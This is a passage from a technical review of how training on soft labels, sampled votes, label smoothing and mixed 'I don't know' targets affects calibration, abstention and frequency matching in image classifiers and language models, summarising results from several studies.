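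The first two rows are statistically indistinguishable on every measure. A third version, which cycled through each image's actual votes in a fixed order, did equally well. Training on contradictory labels for hundreds of epochs therefore produced the same uncertainty as training on soft labels, including on images outside the training set. The networks' predictions still differed substantially from people's votes, though. A network that reproduced the votes exactly would have a soft NLL of about 0.15, the average entropy of the votes. The soft-label network was 0.36 above this minimum, and the majority-vote network was 0.57 above it.

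The two versions ended up with different weights. The loss surface was much flatter around the sampled-vote solution, with a maximum curvature of 105 compared with 242 for soft labels. Along a straight line between the two sets of weights, the loss peaked about 2 higher than at the ends. Sampling also added noise to training, mostly on the images that annotators disagreed about most, as the s(1 − s) formula implies. None of these differences measurably changed accuracy or calibration on new images.

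Label smoothing improved the soft NLL from 0.728 to 0.626 and the ECE from 0.070 to 0.060, so the network was less overconfident on average than the one trained on plain majority votes. But the entropy correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Neither network trained on split votes, yet the uncertainty of the one without smoothing matched annotators' disagreement more closely. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, had the highest accuracy at 88.2% but the worst ECE at 0.098, so a softer target doesn't guarantee better calibration.

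### What the two controls rule out

The last row of the table comes from a control in which Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each image the vote distribution of another image, chosen at random. The total disagreement in the training set stayed the same, but accuracy fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. A network that gives each of ten categories a probability of 10% has a soft NLL of ln 10, or 2.303. The network trained on shuffled votes had a soft NLL of 2.297, so it had learned almost nothing except the average vote distribution.

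Its ECE was 0.029, better than the majority-vote network's 0.070, because it gave its top category a probability of a little over 10% and was right about 12% of the time. Like the model that reports 60% confidence on every question, it scores well on ECE but doesn't help anyone decide which predictions to trust.

The collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence about doubt than it appears, because the shuffle moved the answers along with the doubt. A clear picture of a frog might have received a near-unanimous vote for "truck". A better control would shuffle distributions only among images with the same majority label, so that a blurry picture of a cat might receive the votes from a clear one. The category averages that Peterson and colleagues tried are close to this, and for the VGG network they worsened the cross-entropy against people's votes by only 0.08. In the World Cup example, the equivalent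 control would swap mixing ratios between questions but keep "Uruguay" as the answer. If the frequency-matching argument is right, this would leave the answers intact and remove only the link between abstention and knowledge.

In the second control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh varied how long the network trained on one sampled label before they drew another. The soft NLL was 0.503 when they drew a new label every epoch, 0.546 when they kept each label for 5 epochs, 0.605 for 10 epochs and 0.669 for 50.

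A shortage of labels can't fully explain the decline, even though a network with a 50-epoch hold trains on only four sampled labels per image in 200 epochs. A separate experiment limited each image to five votes but still drew a new label every epoch, and its soft NLL was 0.560, better than the 0.605 reached with 20 different draws held for 10 epochs each. A likelier cause is that a network left on one label for long enough fits that label, then has to unlearn it when the label changes. The network also ends training on a single label per image, when the learning rate is at its lowest and there is no time left to correct the balance.

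The order of the ten World Cup copies should matter for the same reason. If a developer puts the six "Uruguay" copies first and the four "I don't know" copies last, the mixing ratio is still 40%, but the finished model will probably abstain more than 40% of the time.

### Does it work with text, and with only a few votes?

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, extended the comparison to language. ChaosNLI annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. POPQUORN annotators rated the politeness of a text on a five-point scale. The third task uses 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, chosen so that images with high disagreement are well represented. For each task, the researchers trained a small classifier on top of a frozen pretrained model, first on the majority vote and then on the full vote shares, and repeated the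 final training with ten random seeds.

| Task | Votes per item | Accuracy (majority vote) | Accuracy (vote shares) | KL divergence (majority vote) | KL divergence (vote shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, hard images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The KL divergence from people's votes fell on all three tasks. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions calculated from their own figures are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%. Accuracy improved on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the other two.

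Soft labels raised the correlation between people's disagreement and the classifier's uncertainty from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the images, with a smaller rise on POPQUORN. A correlation of 0.28 is still weak. People's disagreement accounts for about 8% of the variation in the classifier's uncertainty (0.28² ≈ 0.08), so a user couldn't rely on that uncertainty to find the disputed sentences.

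A common objection to soft labels is that a few votes give a poor estimate of the true distribution. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose an answer, the share among five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 50 annotators the error is 7 points, and with 100 it is 5. A mixing ratio based on the model's own answers has the same problem. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the standard error is 15 points with ten samples, the number Yang and colleagues used, and 9 points with 30, the number Kadavath and colleagues used. But a developer can draw more samples from a model cheaply, whereas every additional human vote costs money.

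Poor estimates for single items do less damage than one might expect, as long as the errors are random. The slope of the loss is linear in the target shares, so a target that is too high on one item and too low on a similar one gives the correct slope on average. This works if the network treats the two items alike instead of memorizing each one. The POPQUORN results, with 6.7 votes per item, fit this account, as does the experiment in which Gheibi and Ghazizadeh limited the number of votes. With five votes per image, the soft NLL was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.560 for sampled votes, both better than the 0.728 for the majority label from all 51 votes.

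In that experiment, sampled votes did better than soft labels at 5, 10, 25 and 50 votes per image, and the difference was largest on images whose few votes were least representative. A fixed soft label based on five unrepresentative votes is a precise but wrong target, and the noise from sampling may stop the network from fitting it too closely. But each condition had only five seeds, and no single difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The small samples were also drawn from the 51 existing votes, so they may not resemble real datasets with five annotators.

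Soft labels worsened calibration in a study of emotions with few votes per comment. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, used Reddit comments for which three to five people had each chosen from 28 emotions. They trained a single layer on top of a frozen language model. With an ordinary classifier, soft labels raised the ECE from 0.061 to 0.085.

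That increase may not indicate a problem, because the ECE compares confidence with the majority label. If 60% of annotators hear anger in a comment, a classifier that matches them gives "anger" a probability of 0.6. The majority label is "anger", so the classifier is always right on comments like this, and its confidence is 40 points too low by the ECE. Improving agreement with annotators can therefore worsen calibration on the top answer, and vice versa.

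This explanation doesn't cover the rest of the paper's results. Soft labels should have reduced the distance from the annotators' votes, but for three standard methods it was 0.528 to 0.538 with soft labels and 0.516 to 0.524 with majority labels. The correlation between uncertainty and disagreement across emotions was also lower with soft labels for all three. Only the paper's own method, which averages many sampled versions of the final layer, got closer to the votes with soft labels, and only slightly (0.490, compared with 0.492 with majority labels). Four votes spread over 28 options may be too few, or a single trainable layer may be too limited to use them. In either case, a model trained on each input's own mix of labels can fail to learn how uncertain to be about that input.

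### The same doubt on every input

Label smoothing needs no votes at all. If there are K possible outputs and the smoothing rate is α, the target for output k is

(1 − α)·t_k + α/K,

where t_k is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others. With four options and α = 0.1, the correct option has a target of 0.925 and each of the others has 0.025.

Frequency matching implies that, under label smoothing with strength α over K options, the best probability for an option that is correct with frequency s_k is (1 − α)s_k + α/K. For example, with α = 0.1 and K = 4, the best probability is 0.835 for an option that is correct 90% of the time and 0.475 for one that is correct half the time.

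Label smoothing reduces overconfidence because it makes the loss lowest at a finite gap between the correct option's logit and the others. With a target of 1, the network can always lower its loss by raising the correct option's logit further. With targets of 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.925/0.025), or about 3.6, and a larger gap increases the loss.

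According to the formula, smoothing is also harmless for selective answering if the network is at the minimum for every input. It moves every probability towards 1/K by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. A developer who used to accept predictions above 0.9 could lower the cutoff to 0.835 and accept exactly the same ones. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) explains what happens when the network isn't at the minimum for every input.

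### How smoothing can damage the ranking

Suppose a network gives its top option a probability of 0.9 on two inputs. The option is correct 95% of the time on the first input and 40% of the time on the second, which the network fits badly. The slope of the ordinary loss with respect to the top option's logit is the network's probability minus the target share. For the first input, this is 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, so training pushes the logit up slightly. For the second, it is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so training pushes the logit down hard. Ordinary training therefore correctly separates the two predictions.

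With four options and α = 0.1, the target shares become 0.88 and 0.385, and the slopes become 0.02 and 0.515. Smoothing has added a downward push of 0.07 on the first input and only 0.015 on the second. In general, if e is the probability that the top option is wrong, smoothing adds a push of

α(1 − e) − α/K.

The second term shifts every option's logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The first term is larger when the prediction is more likely to be right. Among predictions with the same confidence, smoothing therefore lowers confidence more for those that are more likely to be right.

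Even with smoothing, training pushes the bad prediction down much harder than the good one, by 0.515 compared with 0.02. Smoothing shrinks the gap between the two pushes from 0.55 to 0.495, a reduction of 10%, the same as α. In theory, then, smoothing weakens the signal that separates good predictions from bad ones, but only an experiment can show how much worse the ranking will be on new inputs.

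Xia and colleagues trained two kinds of network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and a third to label every pixel in street scenes. They varied only the smoothing rate between runs. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the networks had to answer everything. As the networks abstained on more of their least confident predictions, the smoothed ones soon became less accurate on the remaining predictions than the unsmoothed ones. When errors were limited to 1% of answers, the smoothed ImageNet networks could answer almost nothing.

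If this account is right, smoothing should do the most harm on poorly fitted inputs, so Xia and colleagues tested the networks on 40,000 ImageNet photographs mixed with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object. Among the most confident 10% of ResNet-50's predictions (9,088 images), 168 were wrong without smoothing. With smoothing rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the number rose to 470, 774 and 905. Sketches accounted for most of the increase. The error rate among sketches in the top 10% was 6.4% without smoothing and 17.8% with a smoothing rate of 0.1.

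Two further results support the explanation based on slopes. Among smoothed predictions with the same top probability, the wrong ones tended to have a higher top logit, while the ordinary network showed little difference. Uneven suppression would produce this pattern. The logits therefore still contain information about likely errors, although the probabilities no longer show it. When Xia and colleagues divided each set of logits by a measure of their overall size and ranked predictions by the largest result, the smoothed networks recovered most of what they had lost. The same correction did little for networks trained without smoothing.

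Their evidence on text is thin. It comes from one small recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, trained with a smoothing rate of 0.6, far above the usual 0.1. Like the image networks, it made fewer errors overall than the unsmoothed version but more among its most confident predictions.

### Label smoothing in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on instructions and model replies usually raises its confidence more than its accuracy. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1, and measured the ECE on MMLU and two similar multiple-choice tests.

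Label smoothing lowered ECE on MMLU for every reported combination of model and dataset. With the Tulu3Mixture dataset, ECE fell from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral-7B, from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B, and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma 2 2B, while MMLU accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point.

When Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters, label smoothing clearly helped the largest, helped the middle one less and hardly helped the smallest. They attribute this to the size of the vocabulary relative to the model's hidden size, which is how many numbers are in the vector it uses to compute the next token's scores. If the numbers in that vector and in the output layer are limited in size, the scores can't be very far apart. With more than 100,000 tokens, some probability must then remain on the unlikely ones. The lower limit they prove on the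 prediction's entropy rises with the vocabulary and falls quickly as the hidden size grows. Smoothing can only correct overconfidence, and a small model with a large vocabulary would have trouble becoming overconfident.

Gemma 2 2B fits this explanation poorly, because it is a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet its ECE improved more than that of any other model in the comparison. Huang, Lu and Zeng point to Gemma 2's logit cap, but a cap keeps scores closer together, which by their own theorem should raise the entropy limit. The failure in small Llama models is real, but the reason for it remains unclear.

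*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test in 29 languages on one benchmark and 42 on another. Fine-tuning made the models more confident even in languages such as Yoruba that weren't in the fine-tuning data, often with little gain in accuracy. Smoothing reduced the average ECE in every case. After tuning on OpenHermes, smoothing cut it from 0.317 to 0.044 for Gemma 2 2B on the test with four options. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder test with up to ten options, it fell only from 0.159 to 0.153. A fixed amount of smoothing can't be right for every model and test, since they start with different amounts of overconfidence. Higher smoothing rates also lowered accuracy in some cases.

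How overconfident a model becomes also depends on which examples it trains on. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divided a set of science questions into those that Llama 3 8B could already answer and those it couldn't, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of the two. When the model trained only on questions it could already answer, its test accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept growing. Its average confidence eventually passed 85% on both right and wrong answers. When it trained only on questions it couldn't answer, confidence and accuracy rose together.

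Their remedy is to apply label smoothing, or a similar penalty on confidence, only to examples the model already knows. They count an example as known if its loss is below a threshold, which they update during training. Across seven tasks, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues' smoothing also depends on the input. It adds doubt where the model is usually right, because the model's confidence grows too fast there, whereas a mixing ratio of 1 − p adds doubt where the model is usually wrong. Both could improve an average such as the ECE, but only the 1 − p ratio trains the model to identify questions it should avoid.

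These three studies of language models mainly report calibration error and accuracy. Neither measure can detect the problem that Xia and colleagues found in image networks, where average confidence looked reasonable but the ranking was worse. It is therefore still unknown whether smoothing also worsens the ranking in language models.

### Two predictions for "I don't know"

If the mixing ratio for each question follows how often the model gets it wrong, the model should learn to abstain more on new questions that it would probably get wrong. Training on sampled votes from CIFAR-10H worked this way for images, without telling the model which ones were ambiguous. The same experiments suggest that each question must be trained with its own ratio, that both targets must keep appearing until the end of training, and that there must be enough samples or enough similar questions for errors in the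 ratios to average out.

A fourth condition, that the network has a signal it can connect with the disagreement, is harder to check. In an image, blur can be that signal. Nothing in the wording of "Which country won the first football World Cup?" marks it as a question that a particular model will get wrong, so the model has to find a signal in its own internal state. The classifier that Kadavath and colleagues trained on "I know" labels suggests that such a signal exists, but the link may be weaker than for blur. Even on CIFAR-10H, the entropy correlation was only 0.39, so the abstention rate is more likely to track 1 − p partially than to match it exactly.

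Mixing in "I don't know" targets at a constant ratio r should behave like label smoothing that puts all of the moved probability on one output. Label smoothing adds α/K to every output, while a constant mix adds r to "I don't know" and nothing to the rest. The best probability is then (1 − r)s for an answer that is correct with frequency s, and r for "I don't know" on every question.

The change is much easier to see in the model's replies than the effect of ordinary smoothing. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a smoothing rate of 0.1, each token gains a probability of about 0.0000004, which barely changes how often replies begin with "I don't know". With a constant mix of 40%, four in ten sampled replies are abstentions. Both methods lower the average probability of the answers, but neither trains the model to lower it more on questions it can't answer.

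The constant mix may also damage the ranking of the answers. Compared with training on answers alone, it adds a downward push of r(1 − e) to the top answer's logit, where e is again the probability that the answer is wrong. With r at 0.4, this push is 0.38 for an answer that is right 95% of the time and 0.16 for one that is right 40% of the time. The difference is 0.22, four times the 0.055 that a smoothing rate of 0.1 produced. Dividing by the total probability of answering undoes this fully only at the exact minimum. If training stops before that point and Xia and colleagues' explanation carries over to language models, some information about which answers are right will be lost or will remain only in the logits.

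The prediction of a flat abstention rate could fail, because the loss fixes the rate only on the training questions. At a ratio of 0.4, the logit of "Uruguay" is 0.41 above that of "I don't know". Suppose the model learns to give "I don't know" roughly the same logit on every question. If its only plausible answer to an unfamiliar question has a logit one point lower than usual, the probability of abstaining rises from 40% to 64%. The model would then abstain more on unfamiliar questions although its training targets never distinguished them, so fine-tuning with a constant mix is a real test of the prediction.

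## Do language models reproduce the mix of contradictory answers they were trained on?

The predictions for "I don't know" depend on frequency matching, which is easier to test when both targets are answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one copy might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 15 and the other to 2x + 11.

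The main models were tiny by current standards, with 3.5 to 86 million parameters. Krestnikov compared two kinds of error. Random errors changed a step unpredictably, so a problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average, and the training set contained one of them. The other errors came from applying a false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of the same type, so each problem had only one possible wrong solution.

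### A measure on which frequency matching scores 50%

To see which solution a model favoured, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, then calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong_i)),

where P is the probability of a complete solution. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong one it had trained on, so its share would be exactly 50%. A model that had learned how often errors occur, but not which error went with which problem, would also score 50%, because the sum includes all the errors it might produce.

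The table gives this share for both kinds of error. For random errors, it also gives two scores that use only the wrong solution in the training set. All figures are averages over four training runs.

| Parameters | One false rule: share | Random errors: share | Random errors: share against the trained error only | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
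| 3.5 million | 43.5% | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 45.8% | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 46.4% | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 48.8% | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% |

The models showed no preference for the correct solution at any size when the false solutions followed one consistent rule. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. When Krestnikov counted only problems whose two solutions had the same length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

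When the conflicting answers were random errors, the largest model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, and the others gave it less than 50%. In a related test, Krestnikov trained the same four sizes on correct solutions only, so the ideal share was 100%. The largest model reached 99.7%, but the smallest reached only 64.1%, with the rest of the probability on wrong solutions absent from its training data. A model this small fails to match frequencies because it can't reliably reproduce even an uncontested answer, so the low shares in small models don't show a bias toward errors.

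The model size at which the preference appears also depends on the training set. In a second set, each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, but not both. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the share was 50.2% at 3.5 million parameters, 57.6% at 12 million and 59.4% at 86 million. When they followed a false rule, it again stayed near 50%.

The extra nine points may not reflect a preference for truth, because the share ignores any text that is neither the correct solution nor a listed error. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to the correct solution, 35% to the listed errors and 15% to garbled versions of those errors. The correct solution's probability then matches its training frequency, but its share is 50/85, or 59%. This effect would be smaller if the errors followed a false rule, because the model could then predict the wrong solution exactly.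 The published ratios aren't enough to rule out this explanation.

The correct solution's share fell as the number of errors per problem rose. With two random errors per problem, frequency matching predicts a share of 33.3%, and the 86-million-parameter model had 44.9%. With four errors, frequency matching predicts 20%, and the model had 36.1%.

### Why comparing two answers overstates the preference

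Experiments on contradictory data usually compare the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose half the training answers are correct and the other half are spread evenly over 12 possible errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error a probability of about 0.04. When the correct answer is compared with any one error, it has 92% of the pair's combined probability, even though it made up only half of the training answers.

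When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the error in the training set, the largest model gave the correct solution 77.6% of the probability, 27.6 points above chance. The correct solution had the higher average probability per character in 87.4% of pairs, 37.4 points above chance. But when compared with all possible errors, its share of the probability was 9.0 points above chance. Together, the two shares imply that the model gave roughly 59% of the probability to the correct solution, 17% to the error it had trained on and 24% to errors it had never seen for that problem.

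Krestnikov isolated the effect in another experiment by training 3.5-million-parameter models with either one false rule for each type of problem or two, chosen at random for each problem. The correct solution scored higher in 47% of pairs with one rule and 79% with two. The share over all possible errors hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov interpreted the increase from 47% to 79% as evidence that models favour answers that are easier to compress, but has since withdrawn that claim.

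One false rule doesn't fit the general pattern. It added a fixed offset to the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, even though each problem had only one wrong solution and the two solutions were the same length. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so we can't conclude that models never favour the truth over a consistent error.

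Spreading the wrong answers across many different errors also changes what a model outputs under greedy decoding. The largest models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule. When the half of the probability assigned to wrong answers is divided among many errors, the correct answer can be the most probable one even if its own probability hasn't risen.

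*Transcendence* (2024) illustrates the same mechanism with two experts who each usually choose a different wrong action. Both rank the right action second, so it becomes the most likely action when a model averages them, and sampling at a low temperature favors it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated. Errors from a single false rule are as correlated as possible, so greedy decoding can't remove them.

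### When the model can predict the error

Krestnikov also trained models on wrong answers whose errors could be predicted from the problem. In the easiest version, each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, and a single digit of the problem determined the offset. In harder versions, the sum of two or three digits determined which of the same ten offsets was used. In the hardest version, the sum of all the numbers in the problem determined the error, which came from a longer list with an average of about 17.5 possible errors per problem. No model learned this last pattern. For comparison, Krestnikov trained models on errors drawn at random from the longer list. The models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and were tested on new problems.

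| How the training set chose the error | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem (not learned) | 53.2–56.1% |
| From two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule | 49.3–50.7% |

Krestnikov calculated the share over the same longer list for every row except the last, so the number of errors in the sum can't explain the differences between those rows. The fairest comparison is between one digit and two or three, because those training sets also drew their errors from the same ten offsets. The correct solution's share was above 50% when the errors were unpredictable and below 50% when the model could learn their pattern.

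The models did not come to prefer the predictable error. In the 474-million-parameter model with the one-digit pattern, the probabilities work out to about 43% for the correct solution, 24% for the error that the pattern predicts and 32% for the other errors on the list. Perfect frequency matching would give 50%, 50% and zero. The model had only partly learned the pattern, and the low share could just mean that it was less sure of the correct solution. Krestnikov also points out that the training sets for random and predictable errors contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic.

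Krestnikov's 3.5-million-parameter models followed the frequency of a false rule in their training data. When 60% of the training solutions used the false rule, the models scored the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. When 80% used it, they did so in 90% of pairs. An abstention is more like the false rule than like a random error, because "I don't know" has the same wording on every question and takes no knowledge to produce. If these results carry over to abstentions, a model won't filter them out as noise, and they should keep roughly the share of the probability that they had among the targets.

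Krestnikov's models were trained only on synthetic mathematics or altered text, but pretrained models behave similarly after fine-tuning on contradictory facts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) measured the probabilities of both versions of 1,000 such facts, using five wordings for each. The two versions averaged 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, 0.40 and 0.40 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and were almost as even in two other models. Each version was among the two most probable next tokens in about 80% of runs, so the models usually kept both. The averages alone could not show this, because they would also be even if a model confidently picked one version for half the facts and the other version for the rest.

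### Why a network that fits every label acts like a sampler

A model can also reproduce a mix when no single input has conflicting targets. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained an image network to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects. They relabelled a random 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all labels wrong. Each photograph had one label, and they trained the network until it matched every training label, including the false ones.

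On new photographs, the network classified about 30% of cats as objects and made few extra errors on other animals, although its training labels didn't identify which animals were cats. A classifier that minimized errors would call every cat an animal, because 70% of the cats in training had that label. To test whether the match was specific to 30%, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled one of the ten original categories as another at rates from zero to 100%. An error-minimizing classifier would switch abruptly from the original label to the new one at 50%, but the network's error rate rose roughly in line with the relabelling rate.

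The argument about minimizing the loss doesn't explain this result, because with one label per photograph, the loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1. Nakkiran and Bansal also counted only the network's top choice, not its probabilities. They found the same behaviour in methods that don't train on cross-entropy, such as decision trees.

Their explanation starts from a simpler method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If the most similar image to a new cat is another cat, there is a 30% chance that its label is "object". The classifier therefore gets about 30% of new cats wrong, even though it makes no random choices. Nakkiran and Bansal prove this for nearest neighbours under mild conditions and conjecture that networks that fit all their training labels behave in a similarly local way.

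The match depends on whether the network can tell the relevant groups apart. A simpler, fully connected network couldn't reliably distinguish cats from dogs, so it didn't confine the errors to cats. Within a group it can recognize, a network can roughly match the proportions while still misclassifying individual cases. AlexNet, an early image network, recognized 98.4% of dogs as dogs and labelled 20.9% of them as terriers, close to the true 22.4%, but it was wrong 9% of the time about whether a dog was a terrier.

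Stopping training early or taking a majority vote among several networks brings predictions closer to the best classifier's and weakens their match with the training mix. A network stopped early hasn't yet fitted the false labels, so it reproduces fewer of them on new images. A majority vote removes most of the errors because each network makes different accidental mistakes.

Suppose a developer applies this kind of mix to abstention. They give each question one target, choose "I don't know" for a random 40% of questions and train until the model fits them all. If language models behave like these image networks, the model will abstain on about 40% of new questions, even under greedy decoding, and will tend to give the same kind of reply each time someone asks a particular question. Repeated sampling therefore wouldn't reveal that the choice was arbitrary. If the developer instead included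 ten copies of every question, six with an answer and four with "I don't know", the average abstention rate in the training data would be the same, but sampling would produce both kinds of reply to each question.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen distribution

In a random-number experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models can match an even split among ten answers almost perfectly. After training on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama-2 also chose almost evenly from ranges it hadn't trained on, such as 1 to 45, when the prompts were worded in new ways. On ranges such as 154 to 204, its choices varied much more than before training.

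Picking a number from a range is an easy test because the prompt specifies every valid answer. For a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained the three models on 200 first names sampled from US birth records. In 1,000 replies, each model then produced between 442 and 490 different names, up from 129 to 225 before training, and most of the replies weren't among the 200 training names. The replies were still less varied than a sample of 1,000 real babies, who had 714 different names.

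Survey questions are closer to ordinary disagreement, because the model has to work out a different mix for each question. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. On one question about education spending, 53.8% of people called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest chose one of two lower options. Jo fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with each question's answer shares as soft labels.

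Jo compared the results using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. The average distance fell from 0.22 before fine-tuning to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones. The best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. A separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but choosing those temperatures required the survey results.

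The model matched the answer distributions about as well on new questions as on its training questions, which suggests that it generalizes. The match was only moderate on both because Jo kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate set of questions, which usually means stopping training before the model has fitted every training distribution.

Open-ended answers were much harder to reproduce. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read" (49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers). Jo measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's answers, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Fine-tuning reduced the distance from about 0.74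 to 0.60 on training questions and 0.67 on new ones. On about 20% of the new questions, the fine-tuned model still gave none of the answers that people had given.

Jo trained on only 10% of the *Family Feud* questions, so a shortage of data may be partly responsible. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used more data and larger models. They trained on 3,229 survey questions, with separate answer shares for 22 groups of Americans, and tested on about 500 questions from other surveys. They also estimated the distance that sampling different people would produce on its own, which is a realistic lower limit for a model's distance from the survey results.

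| Source of the predicted answers | Average Wasserstein distance from survey results |
|---|---|
| Equal probability on every option | 0.178 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompting only | 0.173 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompting only | 0.138 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 |

Fine-tuning closed 47% of the gap between prompting and the human limit for the 7-billion-parameter model and 41% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Adding training data had diminishing returns, with a quarter of the set giving more than 70% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that another model, Mistral-7B, would need 25 times the full set to reach a distance of 0.07.

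The models also learned to change the mix with the prompt. Predictions for a group were closer to that group's answers when the prompt named it, even for groups that weren't in the training data. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that new questions are harder to predict than new populations. For abstention, this suggests that a model can learn a mixing ratio that varies with the input, but that the ratio will be approximate for unfamiliar questions.

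### Repeated labels and reinforcement learning

A model is less likely to match the frequencies of conflicting answers when it trains many times on one fixed label for each input. The cat experiment still reproduced the mix across photographs, but a photograph's own label doesn't indicate the 30% rate. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image networks, the longer each sampled label stayed fixed, the further the networks' probabilities moved from people's votes. In language models, *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.204 for a model that had over-memorized its training data, compared with 0.145 for a normal one.

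Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when training on the 200 names. A model that reached the minimum loss would produce only those names, so they stopped training when the loss was within 20% of the minimum. They also trained fewer than 0.1% of the model's parameters, and its scores on general writing and reasoning hardly changed.

Other attempts had side effects. Training on survey answers made Jo's model less accurate on most of the MMLU topics shown, while training on *Family Feud* made it more accurate. But the *Family Feud* model cut off about a third of its short stories and consistently left out the punchlines of its jokes.

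Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, also found that training on exact target probabilities with cross-entropy damaged a model's general abilities. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could describe a distribution correctly but not sample from it. When told that a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. The best method without training removed only 19% of the average error across their tests.

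They used reinforcement learning instead. For each prompt, the model produces a group of replies. A reply gets a positive reward if its outcome is rarer among the other replies than it should be, and a negative reward if it is too common. The probability of heads fell to 0.041, which is much closer to the target but still eight times the target value. The model kept most of its general abilities. On kinds of distribution it hadn't trained on, the median total variation distance was 0.38 above what a perfect sampler would get by chance.

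Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for preserving the frequencies of answers in its training data. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. When pretrained models answered directly, the share of samples that gave the most common answer was a good estimate of the probability that this answer was correct. This no longer held after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when pretrained models were asked to reason step by step before answering. Step-by-step reasoning may have this effect because the model can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. A mix learned in fine-tuning may therefore not survive later reinforcement learning, and its proportions may change when the model reasons first.

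## What happens when "I don't know" is mixed in regardless of what the model knows?

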